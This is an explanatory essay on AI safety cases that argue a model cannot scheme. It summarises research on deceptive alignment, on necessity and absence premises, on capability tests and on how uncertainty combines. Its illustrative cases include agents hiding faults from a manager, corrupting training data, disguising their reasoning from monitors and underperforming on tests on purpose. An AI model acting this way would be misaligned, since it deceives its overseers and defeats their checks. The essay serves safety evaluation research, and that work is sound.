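# Arguments that an AI model cannot scheme because it lacks a necessary capability

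## Scheming, safety cases and the meaning of "cannot"

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, or uses it on its own code and research, somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough for that use. One danger to rule out is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. One way to rule it out is to argue that the model could not scheme even if it tried, because it lacks something that scheming requires, such as knowledge of what it is and where it is running. This is called an inability argument, and it rests on two premises. The necessity premise is that scheming, or severe harm through scheming, requires a given component at a given level. The absence premise is that the model lacks the component at that level. The conclusion follows trivially from the premises, but they are hard to establish for a real model.

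### What counts as scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming by three properties that must occur together. The system is misaligned, meaning its objectives differ from the ones its developers intended. It is covert, meaning it conceals its objectives and capabilities from the people who oversee it. And it is strategic, meaning it carries out multi-step plans instead of reacting to whatever comes up. A model that openly pursues the wrong goal is misaligned but not scheming, and its developers can notice and correct it. A chatbot that gives a false answer on the spur of the moment is not scheming either, because it misled someone without a plan.

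Older writing uses a narrower idea, tied to training, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has an objective of its own and learns that training will alter it if it scores badly, so it scores well until that threat has gone. The paper's toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training favours reaching corner A, while the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it heads for B at once, training changes it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

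Hubinger and colleagues propose that a model will scheme only if its objective extends beyond the next update, it understands that training selects it for some objective and has an idea of which one, and it expects the threat of modification to end. The last two conditions depend on what the model knows or believes, so a model's ignorance can look like a guarantee of safety.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemers" for models that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Schemers are a special case of what he calls training gamers, models that understand their training process and aim for its rewards.

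Balesni and colleagues deliberately widened the term to include models that start to scheme after training, for example because of something they read during deployment. A model that knows nothing about its own training cannot scheme under the definitions tied to training, but it still might under the wider one. It could learn from the documents it is given that a supervisor stands in the way of its task, and work around the supervisor. The claim "this model cannot scheme" is therefore stronger under the 2024 definition and needs more evidence.

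### Could it, and would it?

Capability is what a system is able to do, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. For example, locksmiths are able to open their neighbours' front doors, but almost none of them ever do.

An inability argument concerns only capability, and "cannot" has a strict meaning in it. Balesni and colleagues count a system as unable to do something only if it would fail even when no human tried to prevent it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires that the system fail in any setting it could realistically be in, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A model kept off the internet by a firewall is confined, but it may still be capable of using the internet. A model's refusal to write malicious software is evidence about its propensity, so a developer who records the refusal as an inability is mistaken.

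Balesni and colleagues allow a developer to claim inability for a specific deployment setting. For example, if a model can plan a deception only by writing out its reasoning at length, the developer could argue that it cannot scheme in a product that doesn't give it room to write that much. This seems legitimate to the extent that the developer states the setting in which the "cannot" holds. If someone changes the setting, the claim no longer applies.

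### Safety cases and what breaks them

Developers make formal inability arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, where it formally began in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted it. Interest in safety cases for AI models dates mostly from 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that writing a safety case makes implicit reasoning explicit, which exposes gaps and lets readers see how a change in the evidence would affect the conclusion.

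*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard names for the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something; one of the paper's examples is that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence is a test result or other artefact that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

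*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Suppose the evidence is a reading from a wind meter on the ground, and the argument is that this reading is well below the manufacturer's limit. Possible turbulence higher up is a defeater, a specific doubt that would break a step of the safety case if it proved correct. The reading can be accurate and the claim still false, because the drone flies higher than the meter.

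*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) borrows from philosophy a distinction between two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to justify the claim, as the remark about turbulence does. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the crash of a similar drone in the same field ten minutes ago. Both kinds can apply to the claim that an AI model lacks an ability. Testers' failure to get the model's best performance undercuts the claim, while a user getting the model to display the ability rebuts it.

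### Three families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a developer might put into a safety case for AI. For scheming, three families matter:

- The model cannot scheme, or cannot do serious harm by scheming (inability).
- Monitoring and restrictions would stop it (control).
- It would not try, because it has no goals that call for scheming (trustworthiness, or alignment).

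*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the last of these as the claim that the system will not take a course that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. Clymer and colleagues also have a fourth category, deference, in which people rely on AI advisers to vouch for other systems. Deference requires that someone has already made a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

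They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, as models grow more powerful. An early worked example of an inability argument is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024), which gives a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of its claims, reproduced in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025), is that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting "even absent safeguards". Those three words make it an inability claim, because a claim that relied on safeguards would be about control.

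### The three factors

Balesni and colleagues write the risk from scheming as a product of three probabilities:

P(unacceptable outcome through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

A model can cause harm by scheming only if it schemes, and it can scheme only if it has the capability. A model that lacks the capability will therefore neither scheme nor cause harm by scheming.

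Evidence that the model lacks the ability to scheme lowers P(can scheme), and evidence about its goals lowers the probability that it will scheme given that it can. Control measures lower the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome, as does evidence that the model is too weak to do serious damage even if it schemes. Balesni and colleagues call this weakness harm inability and distinguish it from scheming inability.

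Now suppose the evidence leaves a 2% probability that a model can scheme. The developer knows nothing about the model's goals and does not trust the monitoring, so it sets the other two factors to 1, their worst possible value. The risk is then 0.02 × 1 × 1, or 2%, which is the highest it could be. An inability argument can therefore limit the risk by showing that P(can scheme) is low, without any evidence about the other two factors.

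A 2% risk may still be too high. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment. With the other factors at 1, the developer would have to bring P(can scheme) down to 0.1% to meet that threshold. Including an estimate of propensity would lower the risk, but Carlsmith's estimate would not lower it enough. He gave a probability of about 25% that standard training methods, applied to a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its situation, would produce a schemer in his narrower sense. Multiplying 2% by 25% gives a risk of 0.5%, which is still five times the example threshold and depends on one author's self-described rough guess about motives.

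In a fixed setting, a given model either can scheme or it cannot, so the 2% measures the doubt that remains after testing. It can rise suddenly when someone finds a flaw in the tests, even if the model hasn't changed. Doubts about separate steps also add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, which treats the components as independent, keeping the total doubt to 2% requires about 99.7% confidence in each of seven steps. It is hard to see how anyone could measure confidence in a judgement about an AI model that finely. Balesni and colleagues expect numerical estimates in this area to be miscalibrated, and offer the product mainly as a way to structure the reasoning.

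### Why developers like the argument

With the other two factors set to 1, nobody has to prove anything about the model's goals, which would be difficult. Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that there was little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether anyone could, and they gave such arguments only a supporting role. Part of the difficulty is specific to scheming. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pretends to be aligned on the tests that should reveal its motives, so good behaviour on them is weak evidence. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examine a published argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and credit it with a clear claim that "avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly".

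The argument also avoids some burdens of control. A developer who relies on monitoring has to show that it will stay effective for the whole deployment, and that nobody will steal the model and run it unmonitored. An inability claim that holds in any realistic setting would apply wherever the model is used, including in a customer's product. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers do not currently supply.

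Arguments that a model lacks the capability to scheme still depend partly on assumptions about its goals, because a model with hidden goals might deliberately underperform on a capability test. A developer who has to rule that out must still ask what the model is trying to do.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

Evidence that a model cannot do something usually comes from capability evaluations, which test whether and how well a model can do a particular task. The result depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get the model's best performance. It also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated steps.

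Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer gets from such tests to an inability claim. A red team, playing the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or an unrestricted AI system could bring about the unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The testers fine-tune the model on these tasks (train it further, for instance on human demonstrations), and it still fails. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability, that the model will not acquire the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI system would be. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be difficult to justify, partly because no red team is likely to find the best scaffold for a given task.

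Safety engineers make a more general objection. Feakins and colleagues argue that aerospace systems are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a record of test flights without a crash is only one part of the safety case. They think AI safety cases rely too heavily on the developer's failure to find problems at the end. This seems right, especially for inability arguments, where the evidence consists of a model's failures at tasks. But AI developers can only partly follow the aerospace example because, as Lee and colleagues note, they discover a large model's abilities after training rather than engineering them line by line. Occasionally a model's design is enough to show that it lacks an ability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that cannot process audio, as is clear from its architecture and training data,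 but they use tests for scheming.

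## The 2024 proposal for arguing that a model cannot scheme

Balesni and colleagues applied the inability argument to scheming in 2024. They named one required component, scheming reasoning, which is the ability to come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. Their necessity premise is that a model without this ability will not cause an unacceptable outcome by scheming. They concede that such a model could still do harm if, for example, a malicious person had trained it to carry out a plan it could not have devised. Their absence premise is that the model lacks scheming reasoning.

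### Scheming reasoning

The definition supposes that the model has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it. The model has scheming reasoning if it is then capable of both of the following:

1. It can realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and so has influence over whether it attains its own goal.
2. It can realise that it should play along with its overseers for now, evade or disempower them, or try to change their goals, and it can then carry out one of these responses.

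For example, an agent (a model that uses software tools to act over many steps) might be told to keep a factory's production line running no matter what. It then reads an email from a manager who says she will stop the line for repairs whenever the agent reports a fault. An agent with the first ability connects the email with its goal and sees that reporting a fault would stop the line. An agent that also has the second ability works out that it could leave faults out of its reports, and does so convincingly.

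If the agent keeps reporting every fault, it may lack one of these abilities, or it may have both but be unwilling to deceive the manager. The definition concerns only what the model could do, so it includes a strong incentive. In one of the paper's sample tests, the testers urge the agent to pursue its goal above everything else, which makes a failure more likely to reflect inability than reluctance.

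A developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. The first is easier to rule out, because the second covers three responses and the model has to be incapable of all of them. For example, a model that cannot evade its overseers might still be able to wait until they are gone.

### Visible, obfuscated and hidden scheming

Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily someone could detect it:

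- **Visible:** the reasoning appears in the model's outputs, where a human or another AI system could easily spot it. For example, the model might write that it intends to deceive its user.
- **Obfuscated:** the reasoning is in the outputs, but the model disguises it so that a monitor could miss it, perhaps by using ordinary words with unusual meanings.
- **Hidden:** the model can scheme without producing any intermediate output that is visible in the current setting. It might reason entirely in its internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, or on a scratchpad that nobody monitors.

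The scratchpad example implies that whether scheming is hidden depends partly on what people choose to read. If a developer stops reading a model's notes to save money, any scheming reasoning in them becomes hidden, even though the model has not changed.

If a model fails even the tests for visible scheming, and the tests are good, the developer can argue that it is safe from scheming whether or not anyone reads its outputs. If a model can scheme, but only visibly, P(can scheme) is high, though the developer can still argue that the model cannot hide its scheming. That lowers the risk only if a monitor reads the outputs, recognises the scheming and raises the alarm before the damage is done, so the argument depends on the third factor in the product, the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome.

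Apollo Research, where most of the paper's authors worked, announced it in *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024). The announcement reported that some public models in October 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, were already capable of basic scheming, but that people could read the scheming in their outputs. Apollo expected developers to combine three kinds of evidence in the near future: that monitoring of outputs works even when a model tries to evade it, that the model can neither disguise its scheming nor do much of it internally, and that it cannot cause harm by scheming.

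Apollo thought that if models learned to scheme illegibly, developers would need interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal computations. It judged that none of these techniques was robust enough to support a safety case. If a model moved from visible to obfuscated scheming, the narrower inability claim would therefore fail and the monitoring would also become less reliable.

### Absence in the model and absence in a setting

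A developer can claim that a model cannot do scheming reasoning at all, or only that it cannot do so when it isn't allowed to produce intermediate outputs. Many models reason much better when they can write out their steps, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning.

To support the claim about the setting, testers could repeat the tests for visible scheming without letting the model write anything down first. Balesni and colleagues also suggest measuring how many facts a model can connect without writing out its reasoning. The question "Which country is the composer of the song 'Mockingbird' from?" takes two steps, identifying the composer and then recalling the country. If a model can reliably manage only one such step on questions related to scheming, they think it is unlikely to scheme without chain-of-thought. This seems reasonable for a model that has to work out its whole plan on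 the spot, but less convincing for one that has already learned from its training data how overseers respond to misbehaviour, because it has fewer steps left to work out.

Evidence from a model's design is more secure than evidence from a failed test. GPT-2 has no audio input, so no prompt or surrounding software will let it hear, whereas a model that fails a test might have passed with a different prompt. Such design evidence isn't available for scheming reasoning, because nobody can name a component that scheming would require and that a large language model's architecture lacks.

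A developer could try to argue that a model cannot scheme because it lacks certain tools, but Balesni and colleagues warn that this argument becomes harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because the systems could acquire tools that nobody intended to give them. For example, an agent without a scratchpad could keep notes in a file if it is allowed to create one.

### Unable to scheme or unable to do harm

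A developer who argues for harm inability instead of scheming inability has to test for a different set of abilities. They include the ones that developers already test for because criminals or terrorists might exploit them, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Balesni and colleagues add three that matter especially for scheming:

- sabotaging AI systems, for example by tampering with the data that will train a safety monitor;
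- sabotaging AI research, for example by misleading a researcher about the results of a safety test;
- persuading powerful people, or people with access to critical infrastructure, to take extreme actions.

A model can have one kind of inability without the other. It might program well enough to easily sabotage a safety monitor but never grasp that its overseers stand in its way. Another model might understand its overseers perfectly well but program too poorly to do any damage. As with scheming inability, the claim that a model cannot do harm can be limited to a setting. Balesni and colleagues mention a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that has no opportunity to persuade anyone, because its developer uses it only to classify inputs, with no scratchpad.

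Scheming inability is attractive partly because it requires ruling out only one ability. A harm inability argument has to cover all the many ways a model could do serious harm, but according to the paper, every one that involves scheming requires scheming reasoning. The drawback is that the argument then depends heavily on the tests for that ability.

### From a capability graph to a probability

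*Safety cases for frontier AI* outlines a simple inability argument, in which the developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. Balesni and colleagues describe in more detail how a developer could choose what to test and combine the results. They divide the process into four steps and note that evaluators rarely state all four explicitly.

Evaluators start by drawing a capability graph, a diagram in which each node is a capability and each arrow shows that one capability depends on or influences another. The arrows never form a loop. One node, C₁, is the capability the developer wants to rule out. If C₁ is scheming reasoning, arrows might lead to it from the ability to recognise oversight and from each of the three responses. Recognising oversight might depend on situational awareness, the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running.

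Evaluators next write tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph, run them, and convert each result into a probability that the model can solve the task. If the model never succeeds at a task, they can try to estimate a small probability by dividing the task into easier stages, though Balesni and colleagues cite a critique of this method. Finally, evaluators combine the results into an overall probability that the model has C₁.

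The last step can make a large difference. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% probability that a model can recognise oversight and, if it can, a 10% probability for each of the three responses that it can carry that response out. If the three are independent, the probability that it can carry out at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the probability of scheming reasoning is half of that, about 13.6%. If all three depend on the same underlying skill, so that the model has all of them or none, the probability of scheming reasoning is 5%. If no model ever has more than one of them, it is 15%. Evaluators who agree on every test result could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of three if they disagree about how the abilities are related.

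For visible scheming, Balesni and colleagues suggest a simpler rule. They describe three sample tests:

- A filter alters the agent's messages, and the agent has to realise this to complete its task.
- The agent has to secure a server against attackers, which requires it to anticipate what the attackers expect. This measures a precursor of deception.
- The agent has a goal that its developers don't share. Testers check whether it does what the developers want when it appears to be in training, and pursues its own goal when it appears to be in deployment.

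They think a developer could argue that a model cannot scheme if it does not consistently pass more than 50% of tests like these. They made the tests easier than they could have, to leave a margin in case testers fail to get the model's best performance. A model that passes more than half may therefore still be unable to scheme.

One weakness of the rule is that it counts all the tests equally. The third test measures a simple version of scheming directly, yet a model that passed it every time but failed the other two would score 33% and count as unable to scheme. It would be safer to treat a consistent pass on the third test as a rebutting defeater, whatever the overall score. Balesni and colleagues want a large range of tasks for each capability, which would make the score less erratic but wouldn't solve this problem.

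### The same route for cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, the cyber inability template, also works down from a broad claim to test results. It divides cyber risk into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI system could not raise this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who typically has one to three years of professional experience.

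Testers can't let anyone attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template suggests capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player looks for a string of characters hidden in a computer system. These are easy to grade, and testers can give the same exercises to people at each skill level and use their scores to set the pass mark, although volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers. The 50% mark for scheming has no such basis, because Balesni and colleagues do not say how people would score on their tests or what score would correspond to a dangerous schemer.

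Under the template, developers should test at least the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. Visible scheming could serve as the easiest risk model in a scheming case, because a model that cannot scheme when it is free to write out its reasoning presumably cannot scheme silently either.

Each time the template divides a claim into parts, it adds a side-claim, for example that the list of risk models is adequate or that the proxy tasks predict real skill well. A reader can then see where the argument assumes that nothing is missing. Some of these side-claims have no evidence behind them. One is that the only important reasons testers underestimate a model are that they didn't try hard enough or that the model underperformed on purpose.

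Novel cyberattacks are harder for the template to address, because nobody can list the risk models for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template supports its claim about them with evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to connect them. A further problem is that monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards, so they are not evidence that the model is incapable of a novel attack.

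Developers who worried about unforeseen forms of scheming could also promise to watch for them after release. This would be less reassuring than the same promise about cyberattacks, because victims of a novel cyberattack may well notice that something has gone wrong, while scheming involves avoiding detection.

### What the tests have to cover

Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind any inability argument that relies on capability tests. The fourth, sufficient elicitation, is that the model performs close to its best on the tests. The other three are about what evaluators choose to test, and can be false even if elicitation is perfect.

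The capability graph has to include every capability that could allow the model to cause harm in the setting. At the fictional robotics company, evaluators might include the ability to hide dangerous flaws in the robots' code but forget the ability to tamper with the safety checks. Barrett and colleagues found that attacks on the assurance infrastructure could be a route to harm. An agent might fail every test of hiding flaws in code and still be able to interfere with the evidence that the code is safe.

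Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph as research progresses, but they say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it is complete. The cyber template describes this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. A capability left out of the graph is hard to notice because nobody wrote a test for it, so the omission has no effect on the test results.

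**The task suite is complete.** The tests have to cover every capability in the graph, unless there is good reason to think that failure on the existing tests predicts failure on the missing ones. The paper's three sample tests for visible scheming involve getting round a filter, outguessing an attacker and playing along with developers. None tests whether the model can change its overseers' goals, although this is one of the three responses listed in the paper's definition of scheming reasoning. A developer who used only these samples could easily miss a model whose one talent was persuasion, because a model that is bad at evading filters may still be good at changing people's minds.

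**The tasks are relevant.** Performance on the tests has to predict what the model can do in deployment, so the tasks must be realistic and measure the intended capability. The second sample test might not do this, because a model has to both work out what the attackers expect and operate a server correctly to pass. If it works out what they expect but makes a mistake with the server, it fails, and evaluators who look only at the score may conclude that it can't reason about deception. The model might do much better in a job that requires deception but no server administration.

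Tasks that last a long time or involve many people are also hard to simulate realistically. Balesni and colleagues point out that some abilities may become apparent only after wide deployment, when a model interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems. They think larger and more varied sets of tasks can narrow the gap between tests and reality but not close it, and they expect the gap to grow as models take on more complex work.

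### The worked attempt

The paper ends with a fictional example in which a developer tries to make the argument and fails. An AI company wants a limited number of employees to use an agent that creates training data for other models. One such model might convert a partner company's invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can complete tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, which Balesni and colleagues expected leading developers' agents to manage by early 2026. It can run code in an isolated environment and read the company's code and internal messages, but it does not have unrestricted internet access.

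The company considers this a high-stakes use because the agent works on its own for long periods and influences future AI systems. The main worry is that the agent could secretly corrupt the data, which might, for example, cause a partner's invoice model to send payments to the wrong account.

To argue that the agent cannot scheme, the company wants evidence that the underlying model fails tests for all three forms of scheming reasoning. It trains the model on a randomly chosen half of the tests and evaluates it on the other half, so that a low score is less likely to result from poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. In the imagined results, the model does well on most of the tests for visible scheming and shows a basic ability to obfuscate. Humans will not always observe its reasoning during deployment, so even visible scheming could go unnoticed. The company concludes that it cannot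 make a scheming inability argument.

Restricting the setting wouldn't help much here. The company could forbid intermediate outputs, but an agent that spends hours writing code and checking data can hardly work without them. It could have someone read all of the agent's reasoning, but then it would be relying on monitoring, and the model would still be able to scheme.

Better results would not have been enough on their own either. Splitting the tests at random helps with elicitation but does not make up for tests missing from the whole collection. If no test measures persuasion, a model could fail every test and still be able to persuade. The company would also need separate evidence that the graph was complete and that the tasks resembled the agent's real work. Balesni and colleagues describe these as open research problems and leave that evidence out of the example.

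The company then tries a harm inability argument, which fails more decisively. The model passes many of the tests for causing harm, including some that involve corrupting data. When the testers simulate the deployment and instruct the agent to carry out the attack on the invoice data, it succeeds about half the time. The simulation result is easier to interpret than the scheming scores because the task is almost identical to the harm the company is worried about. But the simulation is also a much narrower test, and a failure would have shown only that the agent could not carry out that particular attack.

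## How strong the necessity premise must be

The company in that example never had to defend the necessity premise, because its agent did too well on the tests for the absence premise to be plausible. If the agent had failed every test, the company would have had good evidence that the agent lacked scheming reasoning. That evidence would be reassuring only if an agent needs scheming reasoning to do the harm the company is worried about. This necessity premise is a claim about every way the harm could come about, including ways nobody has thought of.

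### Which way the "if" points

An inability argument has the form that logicians call modus tollens: if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P. For scheming, it runs:

1. If the model causes severe harm by scheming in this deployment, it has component C at level L.
2. The model does not have component C at level L.
3. Therefore, the model will not cause severe harm by scheming in this deployment.

To support the necessity premise, a developer needs evidence that a model without the component could not do the harm. Evidence that the component helps a model scheme does not support the premise. Suppose researchers found that models hide their mistakes twice as often once they know that someone is checking their work. This would suggest that knowing this makes scheming more likely. But the models that didn't know also hid some of their mistakes, so the result would count against the claim that the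 knowledge is necessary.

### Four grades of necessity

"Necessary" can mean at least four things, which I list here from the strongest to the weakest:

- The component is necessary by definition. If scheming means carrying out a plan, a system that cannot plan cannot scheme.
- It is necessary for any system that anyone could feasibly build. For example, someone might argue that no AI system could deceive a person for months without keeping track of what that person believes.
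- It is necessary in this deployment. A model that processes small invoices one at a time, with no memory between them, might be unable to steal a large sum unless it can coordinate many thefts without exchanging messages with its other copies.
- It is usually necessary. Most people who embezzle from their employer probably understand its accounts, but every so often someone finds a signed blank cheque.

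The conclusion concerns one deployment, so the component only has to be necessary in that deployment, even if a model with different tools could do the same harm without it. The developer also doesn't need certainty. Balesni and colleagues assume in their main text that a system without scheming reasoning "will not" cause an unacceptable outcome by scheming, but their summary of the argument uses the weaker "highly unlikely", which is the wording a developer could hope to support.

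The easiest way to make the necessity premise true is to define scheming as requiring the capability, but this only excludes some harm from the definition and doesn't make anybody safer. Suppose a developer decides that only a model that knows it is an AI counts as a schemer. An agent that believes it is a human employee and secretly falsifies safety records to protect its bonus would not count as a schemer, even though the safety records would still be false.

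A claim about one deployment can also turn into a control argument. A developer might say that a model has to be good at hiding to do serious harm, because reviewers would stop a model that wasn't. This is a control argument because it depends on the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues raise this objection to Google DeepMind's published case, and point out that a customer acquires the model but not the oversight that makes the claim hold. The invoice example avoids this objection because it depends on the model's task and memory rather than on reviewers.

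Evidence that a capability is usually necessary for scheming is much weaker than it looks, because a scheming model would not choose its method at random. Suppose 95 of the 100 known ways to sabotage a system require skill at hiding. A model that is bad at hiding but good at planning could look for the other five, and it needs only one of them to work, so the doubt about whether skill at hiding is necessary should be greater than 5%.

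### Adding up the doubts

Let H be severe harm through scheming in this deployment, N the necessity premise and A the absence premise. If N and A are both true, H cannot happen. H can therefore happen only if at least one of them is false, which gives an upper limit on its probability:

P(H) ≤ P(N is false or A is false) ≤ P(N is false) + P(A is false)

The second step uses the fact that the probability of at least one of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

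If a developer assigns a 5% probability that the capability is not necessary for scheming and a 3% probability that the model has it, the probability that the model can scheme is at most 8%. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that at least one premise is false is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 7.85%, which is close to the sum. Perfect tests for the capability would remove the 3% but leave the 5%. A developer who tests only for the capability, and reports the remaining doubt about its absence as the probability that the model can scheme, has assumed that the necessity premise is certain.

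A false premise doesn't guarantee harm, because the model might have no wish to scheme or somebody might stop it. If harm follows a false premise one time in ten, a combined doubt of 8% gives a risk of 0.8%, which is still far too high for some purposes. Barrett and colleagues use a target of 1 in 10,000 in their fictional robotics case. Meeting that target requires a combined doubt of no more than 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.1%. If the developer divides this equally between the two premises, it needs 99.95% confidence that the harm requires the component and the same confidence that the model lacks it.

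Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open problem with their own case, so the right target might be looser or stricter. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions a much stricter target, a failure probability of around one in a billion, which safety assurance typically requires for systems that could cause severe harm. If a false premise led to harm one time in ten, meeting that target would require a combined doubt of at most one in a hundred million. I don't think anyone could be that sure of a general claim about what scheming requires.

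The "one time in ten" figure also needs support. It depends on the model's goals and on the measures for stopping it, which an inability argument was supposed to avoid having to assess. The figure may also be too optimistic. The absence premise could be false because the model hid the component from the testers, and a model that did this is presumably more likely than average to cause harm.

These figures are better for comparing options than for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0 in their study of the cyber safety case, and they note that its creators attach little significance to the absolute values of the probabilities it produces. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one a positive view. Comparisons can still be useful.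 If the doubt about necessity is 5% and the doubt about absence is 3%, halving the doubt about necessity lowers the limit from 8% to 5.5%, while halving the doubt about absence lowers it to 6.5%. A developer in this position should probably spend less time on new tests and more on looking for ways to do the harm without the component.

If the harm requires both skill at hiding and knowledge of the deployment, a developer can also make a separate inability argument for each, and harm can occur only if both arguments fail. If the doubt about each argument is 8% and the doubts are independent, the upper limit on the probability of harm falls to 0.64%. But a careless employee might make both components unnecessary by telling the model all about the deployment and approving its changes without reading them. If the two arguments always fail together, the limit stays at 8%.

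### The threshold dilemma

Most of the capabilities in these arguments come in degrees. A model may know that it is an AI but not which company is running it, or be able to keep a secret for one message but not for a hundred. The premise that scheming requires a capability and the premise that the model lacks it must refer to the same level of that capability. Choosing a lower level tends to make the first premise easier to defend but the second harder.

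Take the factory agent that was told to keep the production line running, whose manager stops the line whenever it reports a fault. Suppose the harm is an explosion caused by a fault that the agent concealed. The component is the ability to give a false account of the machines, and the developer considers two levels of it:

- At the low level, the agent can leave one fault out of a written report.
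- At the high level, the agent can keep up a consistent false account for a month, across its reports, the sensor logs and the manager's questions.

The low level of ability, leaving a fault out of a report, is almost certainly necessary, because an agent that can't do this will report the fault. But any agent that can write a report can probably leave something out of it, so the developer is unlikely to be able to show that the ability is absent. The developer might find good evidence that an agent lacks the high level, keeping a story consistent for a month, because this is difficult. But the agent might not need that ability, because the fault could cause an explosion the same night, before the manager has checked any logs.

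With invented figures for the doubts, the limits look like this:

| Level | Doubt about necessity | Doubt about absence | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out one fault | 1% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeps up the account for a month | 40% | 4% | 44% |

Neither is close to acceptable. A careless developer could add the 1% from the first row to the 4% from the second and report a limit of 5%. This would be invalid because one premise would be about leaving out a fault and the other about keeping up a story for a month. The mistake is obvious in a table but much harder to see in a document that uses "capable of deception" for both.

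The pattern in the table is general. An agent that can keep up a false account for a month can also leave out one fault, so if the higher level is necessary, the lower one is too. As the level rises, the doubt about necessity therefore never falls, and the doubt about absence never rises. The best level to name is the one where the two doubts have the smallest sum. In the factory, that might be the ability to keep up the account for two days, with doubts of 15% and 12% and a limit of 27%. The sum may be too high at every level.

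The choice gets harder as models improve. If the next agent can easily keep a story consistent for a week, the developer has to set the required level of capability higher for the absence premise to stay plausible. That weakens the case for necessity, even though nothing in the factory has changed.

The dilemma is harder to see when terms are vague. Barrett and colleagues object to the phrase "basic situational awareness" in Google DeepMind's case because it isn't defined precisely enough to establish what would satisfy or defeat the claim. They worry that this leaves room to design tests or interpret results to reach a desired conclusion. A developer can avoid this by writing down the level of capability it means before running the tests, with examples of what models just above and just below that level could do.

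### Scheming, succeeding and doing harm

The word "scheme" can cause the same kind of mistake as "capable of deception". A premise about scheming might concern any of these events:

- the model schemes at all;
- the model schemes successfully, in the sense that nobody finds out;
- the model causes severe harm by scheming.

Suppose the factory agent hides a fault in the evening, the machine explodes at midnight, and the manager discovers the deception the next morning. The agent schemed and caused severe harm without needing the ability to escape detection for long. Another agent might hide a worn conveyor belt for years without anyone finding out or getting hurt. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI scheming in public sources, separates these questions by giving each incident one score for the harm it caused and another for how novel it would be to safety researchers.

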